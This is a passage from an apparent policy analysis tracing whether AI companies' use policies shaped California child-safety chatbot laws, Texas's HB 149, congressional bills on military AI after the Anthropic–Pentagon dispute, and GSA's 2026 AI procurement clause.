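The measure probably drew its parental controls from OpenAI's products. Its duty to alert parents applies only where a child's account is connected to a parent's, which is how ChatGPT's alerts already worked. It gives parents control over "memory", OpenAI's name for the feature. According to one of its findings, requiring "readily available tools" such as age estimation would bring the state's rules "in line with where technology is now". A measure with that purpose will naturally resemble what leading companies already do.

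The list of harmful content is weaker evidence. OpenAI's principles and the joint measure both cover self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities, sexual role play and secrecy, but Common Sense's vetoed bill already covered several of these. A drafter could also have found some of the same ideas in other companies' parental controls, such as the time limits and restrictions on teenagers' chatbots that Meta announced in October 2025.

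The measure was weaker than OpenAI's own rules in some respects. OpenAI (2026) says its principles for teenagers prohibit romantic engagement, while the measure restricted romantic role play only if it had certain harmful features. The measure also defined severe harm as significant physical injury, which excluded purely psychological damage. Only the attorney general could enforce its new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. Families could still sue under other laws for actual harm, but not through class actions.

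#### How the ballot measure ended

Other child safety groups objected to the text and the process. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, thought the protections were too narrow and opposed the limits on lawsuits. One critic told LAist that the two-thirds rule would prevent the state from responding to new dangers: "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two".

On February 12, 2026, the campaign groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the ballot measure. In March, a coalition that included EPIC asked the company to withdraw it fully. The measure never reached the voters, and both sponsors later supported a bill in the legislature.

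That bill was SB 1119, and much of it came from the ballot measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, states that the bill and a parallel one "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative". The initiative and SB 1119 require companies to assess the same factors in the same order: the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and developmental stages, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use, and academic research and regulatory guidance. Both also require "timely in-service support" for a child in crisis.

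Legislators made the framework stricter. The June version covered severe psychological harm as well as physical injury, and let children who suffered actual harm sue. Penalties were up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The June version also banned "excessively sycophantic" answers, meaning flattery that keeps children engaged and impairs their judgement. The committee traced that definition to California's privacy law, which restricts manipulative interface designs.

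Newsom signed the bill, named Adam's Law after Raine, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the final law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and crisis resources, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

OpenAI claimed some of the credit. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, wrote in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that the bill "builds on youth safety measures that OpenAI has supported through our products". She had an obvious interest in presenting OpenAI as a leader on child safety, but the shared text supports part of her claim. She also praised lawmakers for preserving responsible uses of memory, which the June version would have switched off by default.

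OpenAI's influence on the final changes is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly tried to lobby Newsom before the vote. Gizmodo could not establish whether this affected the bill, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, about two weeks before the legislature passed the bill. The pending bill may therefore have influenced the product's study hours and quiet hours.

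#### Deaths and lawsuits

The rival explanation for all these laws is that lawmakers were responding to children's deaths and their families' lawsuits. State Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Raine's death three months later can't have prompted the bill, but the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, had sued that company in October 2024. By August 2025, Padilla was citing Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit in a letter to colleagues, published by the California State Senate (2025).

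The committee's analysis lists OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's ban on users under 18 among the steps companies took in response to lawsuits and growing concern. The lawsuits may therefore have prompted both OpenAI's rules and the legislators' rules.

State attorneys general also supplied ideas. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers with a list of 16 safeguards, including independent audits and answers suited to a child's age. The committee marked the safeguards that SB 1119 would require.

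Deaths and lawsuits are a good explanation of why California passed these laws, and why it passed SB 1119 so soon after SB 243. They don't explain why SB 1119 lists five factors for risk assessment in the same order as the company-backed ballot measure, which is almost certainly the source of that part of the law. But Common Sense wrote the ballot measure, and OpenAI's contribution came mostly from product features and rules for its model, with very little from its acceptable use policy.

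Legislators might not want to rely on use policies because a company can enforce its rules without protecting anyone, as a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, showed in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not alert the police. After she killed eight people, the company discovered that she had opened another account.

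Other states are choosing different rules. New Hampshire's 2025 law makes chatbot providers liable if their systems knowingly encourage a child to self-harm, use drugs or engage in sexual activity. New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill in 2026. Supporters of AB 1064 prefer it to California's because it builds on AB 1064's language. One teachers' union wanted SB 1119 to bar companies from programming chatbots to simulate friendship with children, which would go further than OpenAI's ban on romance.

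### Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 1, 2026, has a short list of prohibited uses, much like a company's acceptable use policy. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan contrast it with broad proposals modelled on the EU AI Act. It is far smaller than those proposals and has no large system of duties for high-risk AI, but it could still have borrowed individual clauses from the EU Act.

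Texas's ban on social scoring shares wording with Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Texas forbids government bodies to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or their "known, inferred, or predicted" characteristics in order to give them a social score, if this may lead to certain harms. These harms include "detrimental or unfavorable treatment" in an unrelated setting and treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate". Article 5 lists the same two harms in the same order and contains all three quoted phrases, with minor differences in spelling and punctuation. Texas added violations of constitutional and other legal rights to the list of harms, and did not extend the ban to private companies.

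No company policy matches the Texas ban as closely as the EU's ban does. Anthropic's 2023 ban had none of the EU's conditions. OpenAI's ban is closer, but the policy containing it dates from October 2025, four months after Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas law.

Texas bans developing or deploying AI that "intentionally aims" to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. An earlier version of the bill, HB 1709, filed in December 2024, instead banned subliminal and manipulative techniques in terms close to Article 5. The legislature kept the heading about manipulation but replaced the banned techniques with conduct closer to existing Texas crimes, which include aiding suicide and soliciting a serious offence. Developers had banned the promotion of self-harm years before, but so had many websites, and no documented link connects any of their policies to the bill.

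The word "intentionally" also distinguishes the Texas rule from the California laws. If a general-purpose chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts because its safeguards failed, its developer would probably not have violated the Texas clause. Texas law protects a developer from liability when someone else misuses its system. The developer's own policy therefore remains the main restraint on most misuse by customers.

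The rule on sexual images prohibits developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfake pornography, and it identifies both by citing sections of the Texas Penal Code. In 2023, Texas had already made it a crime to produce or distribute sexual deepfake videos without consent. These older laws explain the rule without any reference to company policies.

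The same section bans AI that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child. Older crimes fit this conduct less well, because it may involve no real child and no image. The ban is an obvious extension of the criminal law, and nothing on record connects it to a company. Company rules could still have influenced it, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already prohibited sexual content about minors, including fiction.

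### Verdicts

| State rule or proposal | Nearest company rule | Nearest other source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Nevada therapy laws | OpenAI's limits on tailored advice | Professional licensing law | No migration shown; common source |
| California AB 489 | Limits on professional advice | Existing protection of health care titles | No migration; extends licensing law |
| Utah's defence for mental health chatbots | The supplier's own written policy | None needed | Legal reference |
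| California SB 243 | Bans on encouraging self-harm; crisis referrals | Lawsuits; older practice on websites | No migration shown |
| OpenAI's December 2025 ballot measure | None | SB 243 | Copied from the law; never enacted |
| Joint measure of January 2026 | OpenAI's parental controls and rules for teenagers | AB 1064 | Some borrowing from OpenAI likely; never enacted |
| California SB 1119 | The same controls and rules | The joint measure; lawsuits; attorneys general | Text from the joint measure, almost certain; no migration from a use policy shown |
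| Texas: inciting self-harm | Bans on promoting self-harm | Texas criminal law; an EU-style earlier draft | No migration shown |
| Texas: government social scoring | Anthropic's 2023 ban | EU AI Act | From the EU, almost certain |
| Texas: unlawful sexual images | Bans on the same material | Texas Penal Code | Older criminal law |
| Texas: sexual chats that imitate a child | Bans on sexual content about minors | Extension of criminal law | Unclear |

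## From Anthropic's military limits to bills in Congress

State legislators drew mostly on licensing law, criminal law and each other's bills, and less on company use policies. In Congress, the legislation followed a public dispute over one company's restrictions. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over two limits on the military's use of Claude. The limits were national news before anyone introduced a bill, and senators were soon drafting legislation on the same two subjects. This is the most promising case of a company's use policy moving into federal law, although much of the wording predates Anthropic.

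### How the companies loosened their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. That month, OpenAI removed those words but kept a ban on using the service to harm people or develop weapons. An army logistics officer who asked ChatGPT to plan truck routes would have broken the old policy but not the new one. OpenAI said some national security work fit its mission, and cited cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

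Its competitors made similar changes. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could depart from parts of its public policy, for example to analyse foreign intelligence, though it kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance. Meta's Llama policy prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. That pledge was in its AI principles, which bound the company rather than its users. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

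The Pentagon already had looser terms than an ordinary customer, so in the 2026 dispute Anthropic was defending only the restrictions that remained rather than its whole published policy.

### The demand for any lawful use

An any-lawful-use term lets a government buyer use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the seller's policy forbids it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put such a term into its AI contracts within 180 days, and a draft clause for civilian agencies followed in March. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* says Hegseth demanded unrestricted access to the companies' technology. Anthropic refused to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for "weapons that fire without human involvement".

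The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but objected to them because current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own.

On surveillance, he objected to the state of the law. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model can combine those records into a picture of someone's life, for millions of people at once. For example, an analyst might buy the phone locations recorded around several protests and ask Claude to list everyone who attended at least three. That may well be legal. If so, an any-lawful-use term would allow it, but Anthropic's limit would not.

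The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in doing either of the things Anthropic feared, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. But it would not accept a contractor's veto. The two sides may have disagreed more about who would decide in a doubtful case than about what the military should do.

On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March. The designation is mainly meant to exclude suppliers through whom an adversary might spy on or sabotage military systems, but the Pentagon used it after a disagreement over contract terms. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, called the administration's conduct "sophomoric". Axios noted that the military had used Anthropic's tools in its war with Iran and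 might still be using them, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a danger.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of February 27. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, which sounded like what Anthropic had asked for.

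The contract language, however, let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The weapons clause therefore forbade only what the government's own rules already forbade, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that applied even where the law imposed none. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. This brought OpenAI fairly close to Anthropic's position on surveillance, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument.

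The relevant department policy is Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that its agreement fixed the rules as they stood at signing, and the contract does cite the directive by its 2023 date. But the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that on June 5 Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days. If the update relaxed the requirement for human control, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI's restriction had relaxed with it.

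### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in March. The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the company had to challenge them in different courts, which is why the results conflict.

A federal court in California held in August that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

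The California decision protects a company from punishment for what it says, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy on the company's terms. The appeals ruling is more worrying for other developers, because the majority was troubled by an ability most of them have. Any company that runs a model on its own computers, or supplies the updates, can change how the model behaves. On the majority's reasoning, a developer might reduce its legal risk by giving up either its technical control or its restrictions on use.

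### Should a seller limit what a government may lawfully do?

The Pentagon's best argument is that it is more accountable than Anthropic. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off the military's funding and courts can review what it does, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. The phrase "mass surveillance" also has no settled meaning, and under an ordinary use policy the company decides what it covers. An intelligence officer who urgently needs to know whether a use is allowed should not have to wait for a supplier's lawyers to answer.

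Defenders of the Pentagon often add that the maker of a missile doesn't choose its targets. Their case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model in the middle of an operation, whereas a missile belongs to the buyer once delivered. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the same fear about missile defence, that renting such systems from companies would let contractors "shut off or restrict these systems for arbitrary reasons".

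On the other hand, companies often turn down business, and the government can buy elsewhere. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, said at the Brookings Institution that it was reasonable to expect any contractor to have views on what the military should and shouldn't do. A seller may also know more than the buyer about where its product fails. For example, an aircraft maker doesn't usurp the air force's authority by refusing to certify a plane above a certain altitude.

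That argument supports Anthropic's limit on weapons much better than its limit on surveillance. Amodei said that Claude was too unreliable to run a weapon alone, which is a judgement about the product. The concern about surveillance was that Claude might be very good at sorting location records, and that the law allowed it. In limiting that use, the company was putting its own judgement in place of the legislature's. Anthropic could reply that Congress never deliberately chose to permit this kind of analysis, since the rules on buying data date from a time when nobody could make much use of so much data. That is a fair point, but it is a reason for Congress to act, and it justifies leaving the decision to a company only until Congress does.

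The effect of a company's limit also depends on whether the buyer has alternatives. In February 2026 the Pentagon had a new agreement within hours, so Anthropic's refusal mostly meant that Anthropic would not take part. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limit, its effect would have been closer to that of a law, even though nobody had voted for it.

The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse instead of punishing the refusal. The designation went further by restricting other defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the military, and the case for respecting elected officials' choices doesn't by itself justify that. A statute would deal with most of these objections, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used and would come from legislators whom voters can remove.

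### The bills of March to June

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. Its main prohibitions covered autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, domestic mass surveillance with AI, and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. Anthropic's limits also covered the first two. Senator Adam Schiff of California was already drafting a bill on those two subjects, and a source told Axios that he hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law.

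Four more bills followed in early June, just before the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its version of the NDAA:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2 would, among other things, ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.
- Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 4, sets design and testing requirements for autonomous weapons. He worked on it with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.
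- Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, reached the U.S. Senate on June 8 and covers both weapons and surveillance in detail.
- Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced theirs the same day. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee.

The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and added substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee included this language in its NDAA, which it sent to the full Senate by a vote of 18 to 9. The table compares the central wording with the two companies' terms.

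| Text | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits, February 2026 | Claude may not run weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved | No mass domestic surveillance, even where lawful |
| OpenAI's agreement | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
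| Kelly's bill | Allowed if commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | No rule |
| HALO Act | Allowed if a named commander keeps "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | No location tracking without a court order or other legal requirement; limits on profiling and on buying data |
| Senate committee's NDAA | Allowed with "appropriate levels of human judgment" | A ban on monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting individuals |

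#### How far the bills would restrict weapons

None of the three texts, Kelly's bill, Schiff's bill and the committee's text, bans fully autonomous weapons. One such weapon would be a drone that flies over a battlefield for an hour and attacks any enemy radar it detects, without human approval. Anthropic would not let Claude choose the drone's targets, but under Kelly's bill the military could field it once the Pentagon's testing director had certified it. Operators would have to be able to supervise the drone and break off an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A designer could use those qualifications to leave out controls that were inconvenient for the drone's mission.

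The HALO Act is stricter. The drone could attack only a designated set of targets, within a specified time and area, and a commander would have to review any material expansion of that set. If it lost contact with its operators, it could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected.

The bill Kelly introduced sets certification rules for weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", so it clearly allows the military to have such weapons. It would require the Pentagon to test them and keep a person responsible for using them. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstate at least this bill's effect when they write that Kelly's amendment would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

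The committee's text goes further, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and proposing a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Someone at Anthropic could accept much of this, because the company objected that the technology wasn't ready yet. But the committee would rely on testing to deal with unreliable models, whereas Anthropic had kept Claude out of the weapons. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which would judge the tests, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds this year.

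#### How far they would restrict surveillance

The HALO Act comes closest to Anthropic's limit on surveillance. In the protest example, the analyst could not use AI to track where people had been, even with purchased data, unless a judge authorised it or the law otherwise required it. The bill would also ban profiling people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Other agencies that receive the Pentagon's systems or analysis would have to follow the same rules.

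The bill also has an exception that could undo much of this. The section on surveillance does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a program that works through location records by itself seems to be such a system. A government lawyer could read the exception literally, though Schiff presumably did not mean to exempt the main tools of surveillance from a ban on surveillance. The exception does make good sense for the bill's rules on weapons.

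Accounts of the committee's text seem to differ. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association calls the text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. These accounts can both be right, because a broad ban can still lack specifics. Without Schiff's clauses on data brokers and court orders, the Pentagon would have more room to argue that studying a purchased database isn't "tracking" anyone. The Association's comparison doesn't fit Kelly's bill, however, which has no rule on domestic surveillance.

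### Where the words came from

The committee's bill clearly borrows from Senator Kelly's. Both require that the design and use of a system let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and the words leading up to that phrase match too. Both then require, in the same order, supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, information for the people in charge, records of how the system selected its targets, and compliance with the laws of war. Both also create a repository of incidents that includes near misses. By the standard applied to Washington's facial recognition bills, this is borrowing beyond reasonable doubt, but it is borrowing by one bill from another.

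Anthropic had no comparable phrase. The nearest company language is Altman's "human responsibility for the use of force", which he said more than three months before Kelly introduced his bill. In 2019, the countries discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention had already agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons.

The other central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, more than eight years before Anthropic existed, and revised it in January 2023. It does not require a person to approve each shot. American officials have long explained that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and against what to send a weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The committee tries to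 supply one with Kelly's list of requirements, and would also turn the directive's existing review process into law.

Even the definition of the autonomous weapons Anthropic refused to support comes from the Pentagon. Its directive describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Kelly and Schiff use nearly the same definition, and Amodei spoke of "selecting and engaging targets" when he explained the company's position. Anthropic had therefore adopted the government's wording before Congress did, a small case of language passing from government to a company rather than the reverse.

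In 2023, a bipartisan group that included Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck proposed the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The ban was not among Anthropic's two limits. The Pentagon had promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

#### The sources of Schiff's surveillance rules

Senator Adam Schiff's office attributes several of his surveillance bans to the National Security Memorandum on AI (*Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026), although surveillance is where one would most expect to find Anthropic's influence. President Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024, and its accompanying framework barred agencies from profiling people solely for exercising their rights and from using AI to infer their emotions, with some exceptions.

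The HALO Act's text supports this, including an apparent mistake that a drafter starting from scratch would probably not have made. Biden's framework allowed agencies to infer emotions for purposes such as supporting the health of consenting government personnel. The HALO Act mentions the same health support but introduces it with "including" where the framework had an exception, so the bill appears to ban what the framework allowed.

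The clauses on purchased data match Amodei's complaint more closely, since the framework's list of bans did not single out data brokers. The House had already passed a similar bill in April 2024, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order to obtain. The Senate never passed it. Anthropic may have helped revive an existing idea.

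### What Anthropic contributed

The evidence fails the test for migration on wording and on older sources, and it is incomplete on the channel from company to lawmaker. Schiff's office says that he consulted "industry stakeholders", defence experts and humanitarian organisations, but it doesn't name any companies. The stakeholders could have included Anthropic, its competitors or drone manufacturers.

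The case that Anthropic set the agenda is stronger. Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance don't obviously belong in one bill, since they raise different legal questions and different campaign groups work on them. Anthropic paired them as the two things it would not do, and within weeks Slotkin and Schiff had paired them too. Biden's framework had touched on both among many other subjects, but no senator rushed to turn it into a statute in 2024. Axios described the issue behind Schiff's draft as the heart of the administration's standoff with Anthropic, and Bloomberg Law named the company in its headline about the committee's text.

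The argument is weaker for Kelly's bill, which supplied much of the committee's text on weapons. The bill omits surveillance, and it would establish an office to reduce civilian casualties, which Anthropic had not demanded. That fits another explanation, the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth announced the designation. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the military used Claude on the first day of the war, and that people speculated about its part in a missile strike on a school that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and on the officials who had failed to update its data. Either way, senators had a reason to worry about AI in targeting that did not depend on any company's contract.

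Trump's June 5 memorandum is a weaker explanation for the bills, because Kelly had introduced his the day before and Schiff had been drafting his since March. The memorandum may still have made the committee more eager to put the directive into law, since a president can order the Pentagon to change a directive but not a statute.

Slotkin and Schiff probably chose their subjects because of Anthropic, which probably also gave the committee a reason to include surveillance in a defence bill. The rules on weapons would have been much the same without Anthropic, though they might have come later. The company's influence came through political pressure after a dispute, and legislators took up its concerns more than its rules. A legislator who agreed with Anthropic that there should be a limit could find ready-made text in the Pentagon's own documents.

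### The NDAA in December 2026

The committee's text is still a proposal, and the NDAA has had more trouble than usual this year. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July because of the war with Iran. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The next day, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Kelly had voted against the bill in committee, despite his amendment, because of its cost and Trump's conduct of the war.

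House leaders also arranged to attach the NDAA to the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters. The limits on military AI therefore depend partly on the dispute over that act. Lee notes that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes for it, and that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until it reached him.

The two chambers also take different approaches to AI. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee text with sections on deploying AI models rapidly and updating the policy for autonomous systems. The Senate bill's contents list includes a section titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026).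 Negotiators could keep the Senate's wording, weaken it or drop it.

As of early December, the NDAA provisions appear not to have become law. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits. The House committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text. Congress has until the end of the year to pass the NDAA on its usual schedule. Until it does, the limits on the military's use of AI remain those in existing law, in a directive that the president has told the Pentagon to rewrite, and in whatever terms each company has managed to keep.

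## Government purchasing rules that adopt or override company policies

The Pentagon negotiated its AI contracts company by company, but civilian agencies mostly buy through standard contracts. One new clause in those contracts can change the terms for every seller at once, without a vote in Congress. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts for the federal government, spent much of 2026 writing such a clause for AI. Its first draft would have overridden any company ban on a lawful government use. The final version, which took effect on October 19, is much milder, but it still takes precedence over a vendor's terms where the two conflict.

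### How a seller's terms enter the contract

An agency that buys commercial software usually accepts much the same licence as any other customer. Many of these purchases go through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts from which agencies place orders. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that these contracts typically include the vendor's standard licence or terms of use. A standard clause deals with any terms inconsistent with federal law.

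By default, the government accepts the seller's acceptable use policy. If the policy forbids using a chatbot to read employees' emotions, a manager at the Department of Agriculture has to obey the ban just as a private employer would. The agency can ask for an exception before it signs.

The documents that make up a government contract may contradict each other, so an order-of-precedence clause ranks them, and the higher-ranking document prevails. In the government's standard terms for commercial purchases, the schedule of supplies and services, which sets out what the agency is buying, ranks above software licences. An official can therefore make a new rule override vendors' policies by declaring the rule part of that schedule, as GSA's March draft did.

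GSA can also change existing contracts by sending every Schedule vendor the same amendment, called a mass modification. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned vendors in April that they would have 60 days to accept the AI clause or risk losing their contracts. Vendors may legally refuse, but those that depend on federal customers have little real choice.

The clause can then affect companies that never signed a contract with the government. Baker Botts, another law firm, imagines a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a large developer's model, which the company rents under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. Under GSA's March draft, the small company would have been responsible for the developer's compliance. If enough resellers had this problem, the developer would have a reason to change its standard terms,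 and might find it easiest to change them for all its customers.

### The White House memoranda

GSA was acting on instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies spend and buy. OMB's memoranda bind agencies and affect companies mainly through contracts. OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers agencies' own use of AI and requires them to assess the impact of certain systems. M-25-22 covers purchasing and, according to Wiley's alert, directed agencies to put certain terms into AI contracts, including protections against dependence on one vendor.

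M-26-04 followed in December 2025. It carries out the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The memorandum imposed transparency and documentation duties on vendors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). These duties concern the model's outputs rather than how people use it.

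The memorandum also declares compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". Baker Botts thinks OMB chose these words with the False Claims Act in mind. Under that law, a company that knowingly bills the government while breaking a material term can owe triple damages, and an employee who finds out can sue on the government's behalf. The firm's footnotes cite two cases that limit this risk. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that the government can't make a term material just by labelling it so, and a later court found a breach immaterial because the government had known about it and kept buying. A cautious contractor would still take the terms seriously.

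### The March draft

GSA published its first draft on March 6, 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), each contractor would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or its suppliers. The clause would have overridden any of their policies or commercial agreements that conflicted with it. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that this included terms of sale the government had previously accepted.

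The draft's ban on refusals did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Baker Botts read the ban as covering system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on use. A vendor would have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful request from an agency. But many refusals come from training, and the draft did not make clear whether a vendor would breach the contract if its model kept refusing.

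Under the draft, GSA would also have let the parties jointly revise several paragraphs for an individual order, including the one with the licence. A vendor could have restored its ban on surveillance this way, but only if the agency was willing to give up a right it already had.

Baker Botts traces the licence to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and describes the draft as a generalised version of the Pentagon's demand. GSA published the draft in the same week that the Pentagon formalised its designation of Anthropic, and the draft's central term is nearly identical to the Pentagon's. No public drafting record confirms the link, but the dispute seems the most likely source. If the firm is right, the draft was partly a reaction against Anthropic's restrictions.

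#### Arguments over the override

The best argument for the March draft is that a single clause would be easier to administer than a different policy for each developer. Without it, an agency that uses several models would have to check each task against several policies, and staff could do the same lawful job with one model but not with another.

Baker Botts replies that many refusals exist because the developer knows its model is unreliable on a subject. Suppose a chatbot declines to estimate drug doses for patients at a veterans' hospital because it often gets them wrong. The March draft would have forbidden a refusal based on the developer's policy and also required truthful answers. The vendor could have tried to satisfy both rules by having the model answer with a warning, but a doctor in a hurry may well be safer with no answer.

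The firm's argument about European law is less convincing. It contends that the draft would have prohibited safeguards that the EU AI Act requires. But a safeguard that the law requires is hardly a "discretionary" policy. A vendor could also usually give American agencies a separate configuration, although maintaining two versions costs money.

Contractors also objected to the procedure. GSA issued the draft through the comment process for its Schedule contracts instead of ordinary rulemaking, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted. It first allowed 14 days for comments. Under a federal statute, a purchasing policy with significant effects outside the agency generally can't take effect until 60 days after it is published for comment, so Baker Botts thought a legal challenge might succeed. On March 19 GSA extended the comment deadline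 to April 3 and postponed the clause.

### The June revision

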